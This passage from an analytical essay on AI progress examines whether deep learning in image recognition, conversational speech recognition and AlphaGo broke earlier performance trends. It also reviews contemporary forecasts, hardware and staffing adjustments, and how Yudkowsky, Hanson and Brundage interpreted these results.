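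Other groups adopted the method quickly. In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Nine teams beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4 percent. A group at Oxford had an error rate of 27.0 percent in 2012, using older methods, then 15.2 percent in 2013 and 7.3 percent in 2014. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus examined what the layers in AlexNet's design responded to and found versions that performed better. Zeiler's company, Clarifai, won the 2013 contest.

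The method took longer to transform object detection, a harder task in which a program must find and mark every object in a picture. The contest added this task in 2013, and the best score nearly doubled in 2014, from 22.6 to 43.9 percent average precision. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed most of the gain to better algorithms, since each addition of training data they examined raised the score by only one to four points.

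This is evidence against the idea that a surprising result gives its makers a lasting advantage, and it fits Hanson's view that innovations spread readily. But the Toronto team made copying easy by publishing its method and its code for graphics processors, so the contest cannot show how long a more secretive team would have stayed ahead.

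## Speech recognition, 2009–2016

AlexNet's lead over the trend was hard to measure because the ImageNet competition had only two earlier winners. Speech recognition offers a better test of whether deep learning broke a trend, because laboratories had been publishing error rates on telephone conversations since the mid-1990s. Hsu notes that Hinton's students first succeeded with GPU-trained networks in speech recognition, and that success with images would then suggest the method was general.

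### The Switchboard test

The conversations come from Switchboard, a collection that Texas Instruments recorded in 1990. It contains 2,438 calls of five to ten minutes among 520 American speakers, according to *Many uses, many annotations for large speech corpora*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran evaluations in which several laboratories transcribed the same calls, and its test from 2000 became the usual benchmark. The test has two parts of about 21,000 words each. One part has about two hours of Switchboard calls, in which strangers discuss a set topic. The other has calls from CallHome, a collection in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

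The score is the word error rate:

Word error rate = (substitutions + omissions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose someone says "I think it was in June" and the program writes "I think was in a tune". It has left out "it", added "a" and replaced "June" with "tune". That is three errors in six spoken words, an error rate of 50 percent.

Conversation is much harder to transcribe than speech read aloud, because people hesitate, correct themselves and run words together. According to *Learning string edit distance*, in the summer of 1996 the same technology got more than 45 percent of words wrong on Switchboard conversations and less than 5 percent on read speech.

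### A long decline, then a plateau

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives earlier error rates of 43 percent for a good program in 1995, 19.3 percent for Cambridge University's in 2000, and 15.2 percent for IBM's in 2004. The error rate therefore fell by about 15 percent a year until 2000, and then by about 6 percent a year until 2004.

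These figures come from different sets of calls, which affects the error rates considerably. One 2011 program got 23.6 percent of words wrong on NIST's 2000 test and 27.4 percent wrong on calls from 2003. That difference equals more than a year of progress at the average pace from 1995 to 2004.

The IBM team described 2004 as the height of the older technology, and little seemed to change for some years afterwards. In a January 2012 talk reported in Grace's survey of software, the speech researcher Roger Moore argued that the error rate for conversational speech was approaching a floor of 20 to 50 percent. Two laboratories had error rates below 20 percent on Switchboard by 2004, so Moore may also have had harder recordings in mind.

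Pessimism was understandable, because more data seemed to help less and less. Each time researchers multiplied the training data by a given factor, the error fell by roughly the same number of points. *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Moore, 2003) had extrapolated such curves for broadcast news. According to Grace, they reached zero errors at between 600,000 and 10 million hours of speech, or 68 to 1,100 years of continuous listening.

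### Replacing one component

A speech recogniser of the 2000s worked in four steps:

1. It cut the sound into short overlapping slices, each 25 thousandths of a second long, and described each slice with a few dozen numbers.
2. An *acoustic model* scored how well each slice fitted each of several thousand possible speech sounds.
3. A *hidden Markov model*, a statistical description of how sounds follow one another, allowed for people speaking at different speeds.
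4. A *language model* favoured sequences of words that people often use.

For decades the acoustic model had been a Gaussian mixture model, which represents each sound as a blend of bell curves. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explained how four groups, at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, had replaced it with a deep neural network. The network took as input a slice of audio and its neighbours, typically 11 slices in all, and gave a probability for each possible sound. The other parts of the recogniser could stay the same, and the network was trained on labels that the older system had produced.

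The idea of using neural networks for speech recognition was about twenty years old, but the early networks had only one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) because the computers and training methods of the time could not handle more. From 2009 deep networks did well on TIMIT, a small set of recorded sentences, though conventional methods improved by a similar amount at about the same time. In a larger experiment, on 24 hours of voice searches from Microsoft's Bing, a deep-network acoustic model cut the share of sentences with errors from 36.2 to 30.4 percent, a relative reduction of about 16 percent.

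*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported results on two sets of phone calls. On calls from Fisher, a collection made later than Switchboard but in much the same way, word error fell from 27.4 to 18.5 percent, about a third. On the Switchboard calls in the 2000 test, it fell from 23.6 to 16.1 percent.

Hinton and colleagues broke the improvement on the Fisher calls into stages:

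| Acoustic model | Hours of training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 309 | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 309 | 29.4% |
| The same, with neighbouring slices | 309 | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 309 | 19.6% |
| The same, with more accurate labels | 309 | 18.6% |
| The same, with many connections removed | 309 | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixture, adapted to each speaker | 2,000 | 18.6% |

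A one-layer network performed worse than the old method, and most of the gain came from adding layers. The one-layer and seven-layer networks had the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain that gain.

In the last row, the older method did almost as well as the new one when it had nearly seven times as much training speech and made several passes over each call. Seide and colleagues had compared two acoustic models on equal data, which is the right way to find out which is better, but the best transcripts anyone could produce hardly improved in 2011. On the 2000 test, the new system had an error rate of 16.1 percent, against 17.1 percent for the strongest older system in the comparison.

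The gain on these calls was also unusually large. Elsewhere, the networks cut errors by 7 percent on broadcast news, 9 percent on YouTube videos and 23 percent on Google's voice input, where the older system had been trained on far more speech.

### The size of the 2011 jump

Because the two acoustic models were compared at the same moment, there are no elapsed years to subtract. On an exponential trend, the size of the jump is the fall in the logarithm of the error, 0.39, divided by the yearly fall beforehand:

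| Assumed earlier trend | Yearly fall in error | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Long decline, 1995–2004 | 11% | 3 years |
| Slower decline, 2000–2004 | 6% | 7 years |
| Near-plateau | 1% | 39 years |
| Almost flat | 0.1% | About 390 years |

Both measured trends put the jump below the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity. Calculated in percentage points, it equals 3 and 9 years of progress at the earlier rates. The last two rows use invented rates to show how a plateau affects the calculation. As the earlier rate approaches zero, the number of years grows without limit, even though the gain stays the same. Anyone who accepted Moore's floor would therefore have had to count almost any later improvement as an enormous jump.

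The larger estimates also use the 27.4 percent system as their baseline, though it was never a record. Measured against the strongest older system on the 2000 test, the jump equals about half a year of progress at the rate of the long decline, or one year at the rate of the slower one. Even at 1 percent a year, it equals only six years of progress.

### Five years of faster progress

| Date | Laboratory | Error on the 2000 Switchboard calls |
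|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Microsoft | 16.1% |
| 2014 | IBM | 10.4% |
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| April 2016 | IBM | 6.6% |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.9% |

*The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Sercu and colleagues, 2016) reported the April 2016 result, and *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported the last one. Over these five years the error rate fell by about 18 percent a year, so every two years it fell by about the same proportion as it had with the switch to neural networks in 2011.

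This is three times the pace of 2000 to 2004 but only slightly faster than the 15 percent a year of the late 1990s. Deep learning sped up progress, but much of the speedup was a return to an earlier pace. If the error had kept falling after 2004 at its average pace from 1995 to 2004, it would have reached 5.9 percent in about 2012 instead of 2016. At the slower pace of 2000 to 2004, it would have taken until about 2020. Image recognition, by contrast, had no comparable period of fast progress before 2012 in its short record.

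Much of the later progress came from small improvements. Xiong and colleagues wrote that the basic structures of their networks had been known for a long time, and credited their results to careful engineering. With one of their acoustic models, a series of better language models reduced the error rate from 8.6 to 6.6 percent. The first step reduced it by a full percentage point, and no later step reduced it by more than 0.3 points. The team also borrowed the shortcut connections that Microsoft's image researchers had used to win ImageNet in 2015.

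Other groups wanted to replace the whole chain of components with a single network. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) described such a system for English and Mandarin, built at the Chinese company Baidu. Training was seven times faster than in the team's previous system, so experiments took days instead of weeks. Xiong and colleagues cited Deep Speech 2 as having reached human level on carefully read newspaper text. On Switchboard, however, the IBM team found in April 2016 that single-network systems still did worse than those that kept the older framework.

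Researchers found the pace of progress hard to judge. In May 2015 the IBM researchers extrapolated from past trends and expected human accuracy on Switchboard "within the next decade", which they thought would probably require several orders of magnitude more training data. Eleven months later they thought further gains would be "considerably harder to get" and would probably need both a breakthrough in single-network methods and much more data. Six months after that, Microsoft announced human parity, still using the older framework and about the same 2,000 hours of training speech.

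### What "human parity" measured

Microsoft's announcement of human parity in October 2016 depended more on a new estimate of human performance than on a better program. Researchers had long put the human error rate on Switchboard at about 4 percent, a figure that Xiong and colleagues traced to a "personal communication" cited in a 1997 article. Measured against that figure, IBM's program was 2.6 points behind people in April 2016. By October, the best program's error rate had fallen by 0.7 points, and Microsoft had raised the estimate of human error by 1.9 points.

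To get the new figure, Microsoft added the test calls to the recordings it sent every week to a commercial transcription company, without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each recording and another checked the transcript. They made errors on 5.9 percent of the words in the Switchboard calls and 11.3 percent in the CallHome calls. The program's error rates were 5.9 and 11.1 percent. On Switchboard, it made about a dozen fewer errors than the people did, out of more than 21,000 words.

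This is a fair measure of ordinary professional work, but more careful transcribers do better. Xiong and colleagues cited error rates of 4.1 to 4.5 percent for extremely careful transcription of a different test. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) repeated the measurement in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, using three transcribers and a senior checker. The transcribers' first pass took 12 to 14 times the length of each recording. After checking, the best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome. By that standard, the 2016 program was close to human level on Switchboard, where strangers discuss a set topic, but far from it on CallHome, where friends chat.

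Saon and colleagues also found that 36 of the test's 40 Switchboard speakers appear in the training data. This was a problem because their programs were very good at memorising how particular people speak. Microsoft's researchers added "Towards" to the title of their journal version, *Towards Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2018), and described the human error rate as one for "commercial bulk transcription".

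These corrections weaken the claim about human ability much more than they weaken the trend, because the fall in error rate from 16.1 to 5.9 percent was measured on the same calls. Years of work on one test can still exaggerate progress. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) warned that recognisers worked only "for some people, most of the time".

### Who noticed, and who gained a lead

Safety researchers seem to have paid little attention to the change in speech recognition. Grace's survey, their main source of data, repeated Moore's floor at the end of 2013 and reprinted a NIST chart from 2009. It cites neither the 2011 Microsoft paper nor the 2012 joint paper. A reader would have concluded that progress in speech recognition had stalled, when it had resumed two years earlier. At least one researcher behind the early agendas knew otherwise, since Dario Amodei worked on Deep Speech 2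 before he helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

The 2011 result was also a public warning of what might happen in image recognition. A year before AlexNet, a deep network had outperformed a highly refined older method given equal data. This supports the idea that earlier progress foreshadows later surprises, although the earlier progress here was in speech recognition, a different field.

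The advantage of deep networks spread across laboratories. Within about a year of the Switchboard result, researchers from competing companies jointly explained the method in a journal. According to the IBM team, deep networks had "levelled the playing field" by 2015, and many groups could easily reach error rates of 12 to 14 percent with much simpler systems than before. Microsoft took the record from IBM in 2016, and IBM took it back in March 2017 with an error rate of 5.5 percent. When Microsoft reached 5.1 percent later that year, it acknowledged how much its work had benefited from other groups' progress.

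The public test may understate how large a lead one company could gain in its own products. IBM and Microsoft used 2,000 hours of telephone speech that anyone could obtain. Google trained its voice-input network on 5,870 hours of recordings from its own service, which rivals could not get even though they could copy the network from a paper.

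## AlphaGo and the trend in computer Go

Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades when Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player on the full board without a handicap.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every line of play. Judging an unfinished game is also hard. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains that a chess program can get a fair estimate by adding up the values of the pieces, but the value of a Go stone depends on the stones around it.

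Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, got around this problem in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many quick, partly random games from a position to the end and counts how often each side wins. It then plays more games from the moves that have done well. By 2014 the best programs of this kind played like strong amateurs.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind kept the tree search and added convolutional networks, the kind of program that had won the ImageNet contest, which read the board as a picture 19 points wide and 19 high. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described three stages of training:

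1. *Learning from people.* A 13-layer "policy network" learned to predict the next move in 160,000 online games between strong players. At its most accurate it picked the human move 57 percent of the time. The best network from any other group managed 44 percent.
2. *Self-play.* A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, DeepMind's training program made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After a day of this, the copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games.
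3. *Judging positions.* A "value network" learned to estimate who would win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on whole human games, it memorised the results and did much worse on new games. DeepMind therefore had the self-play network generate 30 million games and took only one position from each.

During a match, AlphaGo explored possible continuations by repeatedly choosing the move with the highest score:

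Score = average result so far + bonus

Bonus ∝ probability from the policy network ÷ (1 + number of earlier visits)

At first the bonus favoured moves to which the policy network assigned a high probability. It shrank with each visit, so the results gradually mattered more. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout to the end of the game. It used this average to update every move on the path, and when the search ended it played the move it had visited most.

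The network trained only on human games was better at suggesting moves for the search than the stronger self-play copy. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves. DeepMind used the self-play copy to train the value network.

DeepMind also removed parts of AlphaGo to measure what each contributed. All these versions ran on a single machine, though those without networks had no use for its graphics processors:

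| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo with both networks and playouts | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without playouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in the test | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo's policy network alone, with no search | 1,517 |
| AlphaGo with playouts but neither network | 1,457 |

Without its policy and value networks, AlphaGo was much weaker than the Go program Crazy Stone. Adding the policy network raised its rating by 959 points, and then adding the value network raised it by another 474. Most of the gain therefore came from a network that predicted human moves, a kind of network other groups were already trying to build.

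### The two matches

From 5 to 9 October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the last three European championships. AlphaGo won all five formal games, as well as three of five faster, informal games that both sides had agreed would not count. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result in *AlphaGo* on 27 January 2016.

In March 2016 a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) later described what DeepMind had changed in the five months between the match against Fan Hui and this one. DeepMind had enlarged both networks and trained them for longer. It had also trained the value network on games played by the whole of AlphaGo, rather than by the policy network alone, and repeated this several times. The new version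 was rated 3,739, compared with 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui.

### The size of the lead

On DeepMind's scale, a lead of 230 points gives a 79 percent chance of winning and corresponds to roughly one amateur dan. At the old pace of about one dan a year, AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone in October 2015 was worth:

(3,140 − 1,929) ÷ 230 ≈ 5 years

For the Lee Sedol version, one also has to subtract the five months between the matches.

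| Version of AlphaGo | Lead over Crazy Stone | Jump at one dan a year | Jump at half a dan a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine, 2015 | 961 points | 4 years | 8 years |
| Fan Hui match | 1,211 points | 5 years | 11 years |
| Lee Sedol match | 1,810 points | 7 years | 15 years |

On the long trend, every version falls short of the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity. The last column shows how a recent slowdown to half a dan a year would affect the result. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in July 2014 that progress had been slower over the past few years, and Brundage saw a slowdown in the highest ranks that programs had reached on KGS, an online Go server. Neither gave a rate, so half a dan a year is only an illustration. Someone who thought the slowdown would last could reasonably have called AlphaGo a moderate discontinuity.

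DeepMind's handicap games provide a check on the conversion from rating points to stones. Four handicap stones raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points. Under DeepMind's rules, four stones equal three free moves, so each move was worth about 200 points. At that rate, AlphaGo's October lead was about six stones instead of five.

Games against people suggest a much smaller jump. In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda, a leading Japanese professional, with a four-stone handicap. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts a four-stone handicap as three and a half stones. If programs had kept gaining a stone a year, they would have reached Yoda's level around September 2017, 18 months after the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo's 4–1 win suggests that it was about one dan stronger than Lee, which would put it two and a half years ahead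 of the trend instead of one and a half.

These estimates rest on very few games, and another program, Zen, lost to Yoda with a similar handicap. But the difference between about two years and seven is too large to ignore. DeepMind could connect its ratings of programs to human ratings only through the ten games with Fan Hui, and games between programs may exaggerate differences in strength. If Lee was three or four stones stronger than Crazy Stone and AlphaGo was nearly eight dan stronger, Lee should have had almost no chance against AlphaGo, yet he won a game.

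### What forecasters had expected

Most claims that AlphaGo was a surprise relied on predictions about when a program would beat the best players. After the game with Yoda, Coulom told *Wired* that a win without a handicap might take ten years, adding, "I do not like to make predictions." In *Superintelligence*, published later that year, Bostrom wrote that programs had been improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that rate continued.

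Others had expected it sooner. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, also predicted that it would take about ten years, though he doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, the author of the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend and expected programs to pass the best humans in four years. Michael Bowling, who had recently built a program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five years at most.

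| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted date | When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | 2007 | About 2017 | 1 year early |
| Yamashita | 2011 | About 2015 | 1 year late |
| Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 | 8 years early |
| Bostrom | 2014 | About 2024 | 8 years early |
| Bowling | 2015 | 2020 at the latest | 4 years before the limit |

If the test is beating the top-ranked player, the date moves slightly, to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. That was seven years before Bostrom's date and two years after Yamashita's. Bowling gave an upper limit, which AlphaGo did not contradict.

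Bostrom and Yamashita both extrapolated from past progress, yet the dates they predicted are nine years apart. The difference may be partly due to units. On computer-go.info's scale, professional grades are only a third of a stone apart, so a program with the strength of a 6-dan amateur is nine grades but only three stones below a 9-dan professional. A program gaining one grade a year would catch up around 2023, and one gaining a stone a year would catch up around 2017. Whatever the reason for Bostrom's figure, the eight-year error in his forecast does not imply that progress jumped by eight years.

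Silver and colleagues described a win over a professional as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away", citing one work from 2000, one from 2002 and the 2014 article in *Wired*. That view was correct in 2000 and 2002, since AlphaGo's first such win came more than a decade later. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go and thought Coulom's view had received too much attention. Alex Champandard recalled that game-AI experts at a meeting he attended about a year before the announcement generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

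Still, Coulom knew computer Go as well as anyone, and *Wired* found many players who doubted that programs would ever reach the top. Opinion changed quickly after DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result. Just before AlphaGo played Lee, users of the forecasting sites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open put its chance of winning at about 65 percent.

### Warning signs, December 2014 to January 2016

Ten months before the Fan Hui match, two groups showed that a neural network could play reasonable Go without looking ahead. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey reported training an eight-layer network on professional games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it won 86 percent of its games against GNU Go, an older program based on conventional search. *MIT Technology Review* ran a headline predicting that neural networks would soon beat the best human players.

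That month Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver also shared a draft of *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) on the mailing list for Go programmers. All four later worked on AlphaGo, and Sutskever had helped build AlexNet. Readers of the list could therefore have known that Google researchers were applying deep learning to Go.

Without search, neither of the two early networks came close to the best programs. Maddison's won 11 percent of its games against Pachi, a free program at the level of a 2-dan amateur, and Clark and Storkey's won 12 percent against the slightly weaker Fuego. AlphaGo's self-play network, also without search, won 85 percent against Pachi. The early results showed that the method was promising, but it would have been hard to predict from them that a program would beat a professional within a year.

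Other programmers adopted the method during 2015. On 3 and 4 October, the weekend before AlphaGo's first game with Fan Hui, a new program called nlp finished third at a Japanese tournament, apparently on the small nine-by-nine board. It always played the move its network ranked highest, according to computer-go.info's *2015 CGF Open*.

Two other programs improved quickly just before DeepMind's announcement. Facebook had one or two people working on Darkforest, which combined a neural network with tree search. Its best version reached 5 dan on KGS, a gain of two or three dan in a few months. In January 2016 Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly because its makers had added neural networks.

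DeepMind's comparison included neither Zen19X nor Darkforest. Crazy Stone and the standard version of Zen had reached no higher than 6 dan on KGS, so measuring AlphaGo against Zen19X would shorten its October lead by about a year. The recent burst of progress also makes the trend harder to identify. Someone extrapolating from Darkforest's gains alone would have expected professional strength within months, but gains that follow the adoption of a new method may soon slow.

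Programs outside DeepMind made no comparable jump in their results against professionals. *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, a forum discussion from mid-2016, reports that Zen had beaten the professional Yoko Takemiya with two handicap stones, a first for a commercial program. Crazy Stone had beaten Yoda with four stones in 2014, so programs gained two stones in a little over two years, almost exactly the old pace. The true gain may have been smaller, because Takemiya was a weaker player than Yoda.

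A public rating server might have provided a cleaner record, but it was closed from 2012 to 2015. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the server's highest ratings, which rose slowly up to 2012 and showed a big jump on the full board in 2016. Because three years of data are missing just before the jump, the graph can't show whether the gain was sudden or built up while the server was closed.

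### Computing power, people and data

Brundage analysed AlphaGo between the announcement and the match with Lee. He argued that researchers should compare programs that had similar computing power, staff and training data behind them. AlphaGo had at least more computing power and staff behind it than any other Go program he knew of.

DeepMind published ratings for many hardware set-ups:

| Program and set-up | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
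|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | None | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one GPU | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, two GPUs | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo, full single machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui match | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, largest set-up tested | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Brundage quoted the figure for the largest set-up, which DeepMind did not use in either match. That set-up won 53 percent of its games against the one that played Fan Hui, close enough to half that the difference could be due to chance.

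AlphaGo used different hardware again for the Lee match. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gave the CPU and GPU numbers from the Fan Hui match, but Silver and colleagues reported in their later paper that AlphaGo had played Lee using 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), specialised chips that evaluated its networks faster. People who tried to adjust for hardware in 2016 were therefore using the wrong figures for the Lee match.

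Brundage pointed out that hardware alone moved AlphaGo from a rating of about 2,200 to well over 3,000, a gain of about four dan that took it from amateur to professional strength. Most of that gain came from adding hardware within a single machine. The cluster that played Fan Hui used about 25 times as many CPUs and 22 times as many GPUs as the single machine, but was rated only 250 points higher. This is about a fifth of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone, so the cluster was not the main reason for the lead.

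The comparison on a single machine is less clear, because Crazy Stone used no GPUs. With one GPU, AlphaGo was 252 points ahead of Crazy Stone, or about one dan. A second GPU more than tripled the estimated lead, to 809 points, or three and a half dan. The comparison is also rough because DeepMind gave AlphaGo two seconds a move in these tests but five in its tournament against other programs.

Another approach is to estimate how well Crazy Stone would have played with more processors. Going from 32 CPUs to 1,202 takes a little over five doublings, each worth roughly the 100 points that Grace reported:

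5.2 × 100 ≈ 520 points

1,211 − 520 ≈ 690 points, or 3 dan

Correcting for CPUs would reduce the jump from five years to three, but the correction is probably too large, since later doublings add less strength. In 2014 *Wired* reported that Crazy Stone and Zen, running on ordinary 64-core machines, outplayed some tournament programs running on supercomputers with 2,048 processor cores. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out AlphaGo's 176 GPUs, and there is no good way to include them, because Crazy Stone had no neural networks to run on them.

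Subtracting the effect of hardware works only if hardware helps the old and new programs about equally. Part of AlphaGo's advance was a way to use GPUs to play better, and attributing that gain to hardware would hide some of the progress in software. Similarly, according to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, but helped again once programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search.

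Counting only the hardware used during play also leaves out the computation used for training. DeepMind spent about three weeks training the first policy network, a day on self-play and a week on the value network, using 50 GPUs each time. That is about four years of computation on a single GPU, not counting earlier experiments or generating the 30 million games used to train the value network.

DeepMind also put far more people on the problem. Brundage estimated the team at 15 to 20, and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* gave 20. Individuals or pairs had written most of the leading programs, including Crazy Stone and Zen, and university groups had written most of the others. Because the old trend came largely from small teams, we should expect some improvement on it when a large company hires experts and gives them a cluster. Nobody knows how much such a team would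 have achieved with the old methods, so we can't say how large this adjustment should be.

Brundage was less sure about data, and wondered whether AlphaGo depended on its large collection of human games. DeepMind's later program AlphaGo Zero used no human games and learned only by playing itself. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol, using 4 TPUs to its opponent's 48. Its success depended on a better learning method and 4.9 million games of self-play, so it does not show how well the 2015 program would have played without human games.

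The later versions are also evidence of a lasting change in slope. The program that defeated leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 had a rating of 4,858, about 1,700 points above the one that beat Fan Hui 15 months earlier. At 230 points per dan, that is a gain of about six dan a year, although the conversion is even less reliable so far above human level. Faster hardware does not explain the gain. Okun, reporting from AlphaGo's match with Ke Jie in May 2017, wrote that the new version needed a tenth of the computation that the Lee Sedol version used.

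### The missing hardware-adjusted figure

AI Impacts asked for help finding the size of the jump in "Elo rating achievable, adjusted for hardware", in a call quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. AI Impacts appears never to have completed this case, and its 2020 count left Go out. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) instead found that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to beating the best player. It did not adjust for hardware or calculate a jump in years.

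Determining how much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware would require running the older programs on hardware like AlphaGo's, and AlphaGo on hardware like theirs. Brundage suggested trying Crazy Stone or Zen19X on a large cluster, and thought the best comparison would be with Facebook's Darkforest, since it also used neural networks and GPUs. But Darkforest had gone offline after AlphaGo's victory, and DeepMind had tested AlphaGo only against programs without deep networks. The published ratings could support a hardware-adjusted lead of either one dan or four, depending mainly on how many GPUs one allows AlphaGo.

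## How safety researchers and their critics read AlphaGo

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Brundage wrote about AlphaGo in the first months of 2016. Yudkowsky thought it showed that AI could advance in large, sudden steps and that one company could take such a step alone. Hanson thought it was an ordinary event in the history of software. Brundage was impressed, but thought the advance looked less sudden once he accounted for what DeepMind had put into it.

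### Yudkowsky's warning sign

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that people sometimes asked him what would suggest that human-level AI was near. He thought non-specialists took alarm too easily. In his view, Deep Blue's victory at chess and self-driving cars had not been such signs, but AlphaGo was. He had already named "sharply above-trend performance at Go from a neural algorithm" as a warning in private conversation.

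Yudkowsky noted that the search methods that work in chess fail in Go, and that human masters learn the game largely by intuition. He took this as evidence that the cortex runs an algorithm that generalises well to new tasks. If a neural network could acquire the same skill, then current algorithms might be "touching on keystone, foundational aspects" of human intelligence. He was alarmed because the result suggested that human intelligence is not very complicated, though he did not expect deep learning in particular to produce general AI. He also thought it refuted the view that new algorithms never cause sudden gains, even before AI starts to improve itself. He wrote that the next sign might be a similar jump in computer programming, to tasks that people had considered impossibly difficult for AI.

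Two of his supporting facts were weaker than he thought. He said, citing DeepMind, that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend. But DeepMind had written that people expected such a win to be a decade away, and at computer Go's long-run rate of progress the lead was about five years. He also quoted DeepMind's statement that its networks, without any search, matched the best older-style programs. The policy network alone was rated 412 points below Crazy Stone, though a version trained by self-play did beat the weaker program Pachi in most games.

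A commenter in *[Link] AlphaGo*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, objected that Yudkowsky's argument "proves too much". When programs first beat professionals at checkers and chess, someone could have said that searching many possible moves was the foundation of intelligence and that only engineering remained. Chess players use the same cortex as Go players, yet chess programs did not lead to general AI. The commenter added that people can learn from a single example and cope with a changing world, and that no neural network of the time could do this without extensive task-specific engineering.

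Another commenter replied that the brain uses much the same circuitry for vision as for most other thinking, so a method that works for both images and Go might soon work for nearly everything. The first commenter answered that a laptop also runs a spreadsheet and a video game on the same circuitry, though the two programs have little in common. This objection is strong against any inference from Go alone, but weaker against Yudkowsky's full argument, because he also relied on an earlier DeepMind program that had learned many different games.

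### What the Atari player showed

In 2013 DeepMind described a program that learned to play old Atari video games from the images on the screen. A convolutional network looks at the last few images and estimates, for each possible joystick movement, how many points the program will go on to score. The program usually chooses the movement with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. After each movement it adjusts its estimate towards a target:

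Target = points just scored + discount × best estimate for the next screen

The discount factor is slightly less than one, so points that come sooner count for more. Nobody tells the program the rules or which shapes on the screen are enemies.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, described a single, untweaked DeepMind program that had learned superhuman play on dozens of games. He saw it as a test of his 2008 debate with Hanson, who had doubted that an AI system's overall design, or "architecture", matters much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised parts. DeepMind had not needed experts on each game. It discarded human knowledge of the games and let the program rediscover it.

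The word "single" describes the system before training. Brundage (2018) explained in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* that researchers copied one untrained system and then trained each copy on a different game. A copy that had mastered one game could not play another. Brundage had concluded in 2016 that researchers were finding general methods for building narrow systems, which need not bring them much closer to building general ones. A general system would have to transfer what it learned from one task to another, and he thought transfer had not yet had its "Atari/AlphaGo moment". A year later he gave a 70 percent chance of impressive progress on transfer by the end of 2017. After consulting an expert, he marked that forecast as wrong.

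Atari scores, like Go ratings, are hard to compare when programs use different amounts of computing power. On the usual scale, random play scores 0 percent and a professional games tester scores 100 percent. In 2016 the best system that used the same settings for every game had a median score of about 150 percent. By the end of 2017 the record was 434 percent, in line with Brundage's prediction, but the program that set it used far more computing power. The best score he knew of with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223 percent. Marc Bellemare, an Atari expert he consulted, thought comparing the record with earlier results mostly measured the resources available to researchers.

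### The local reading of the Lee Sedol match

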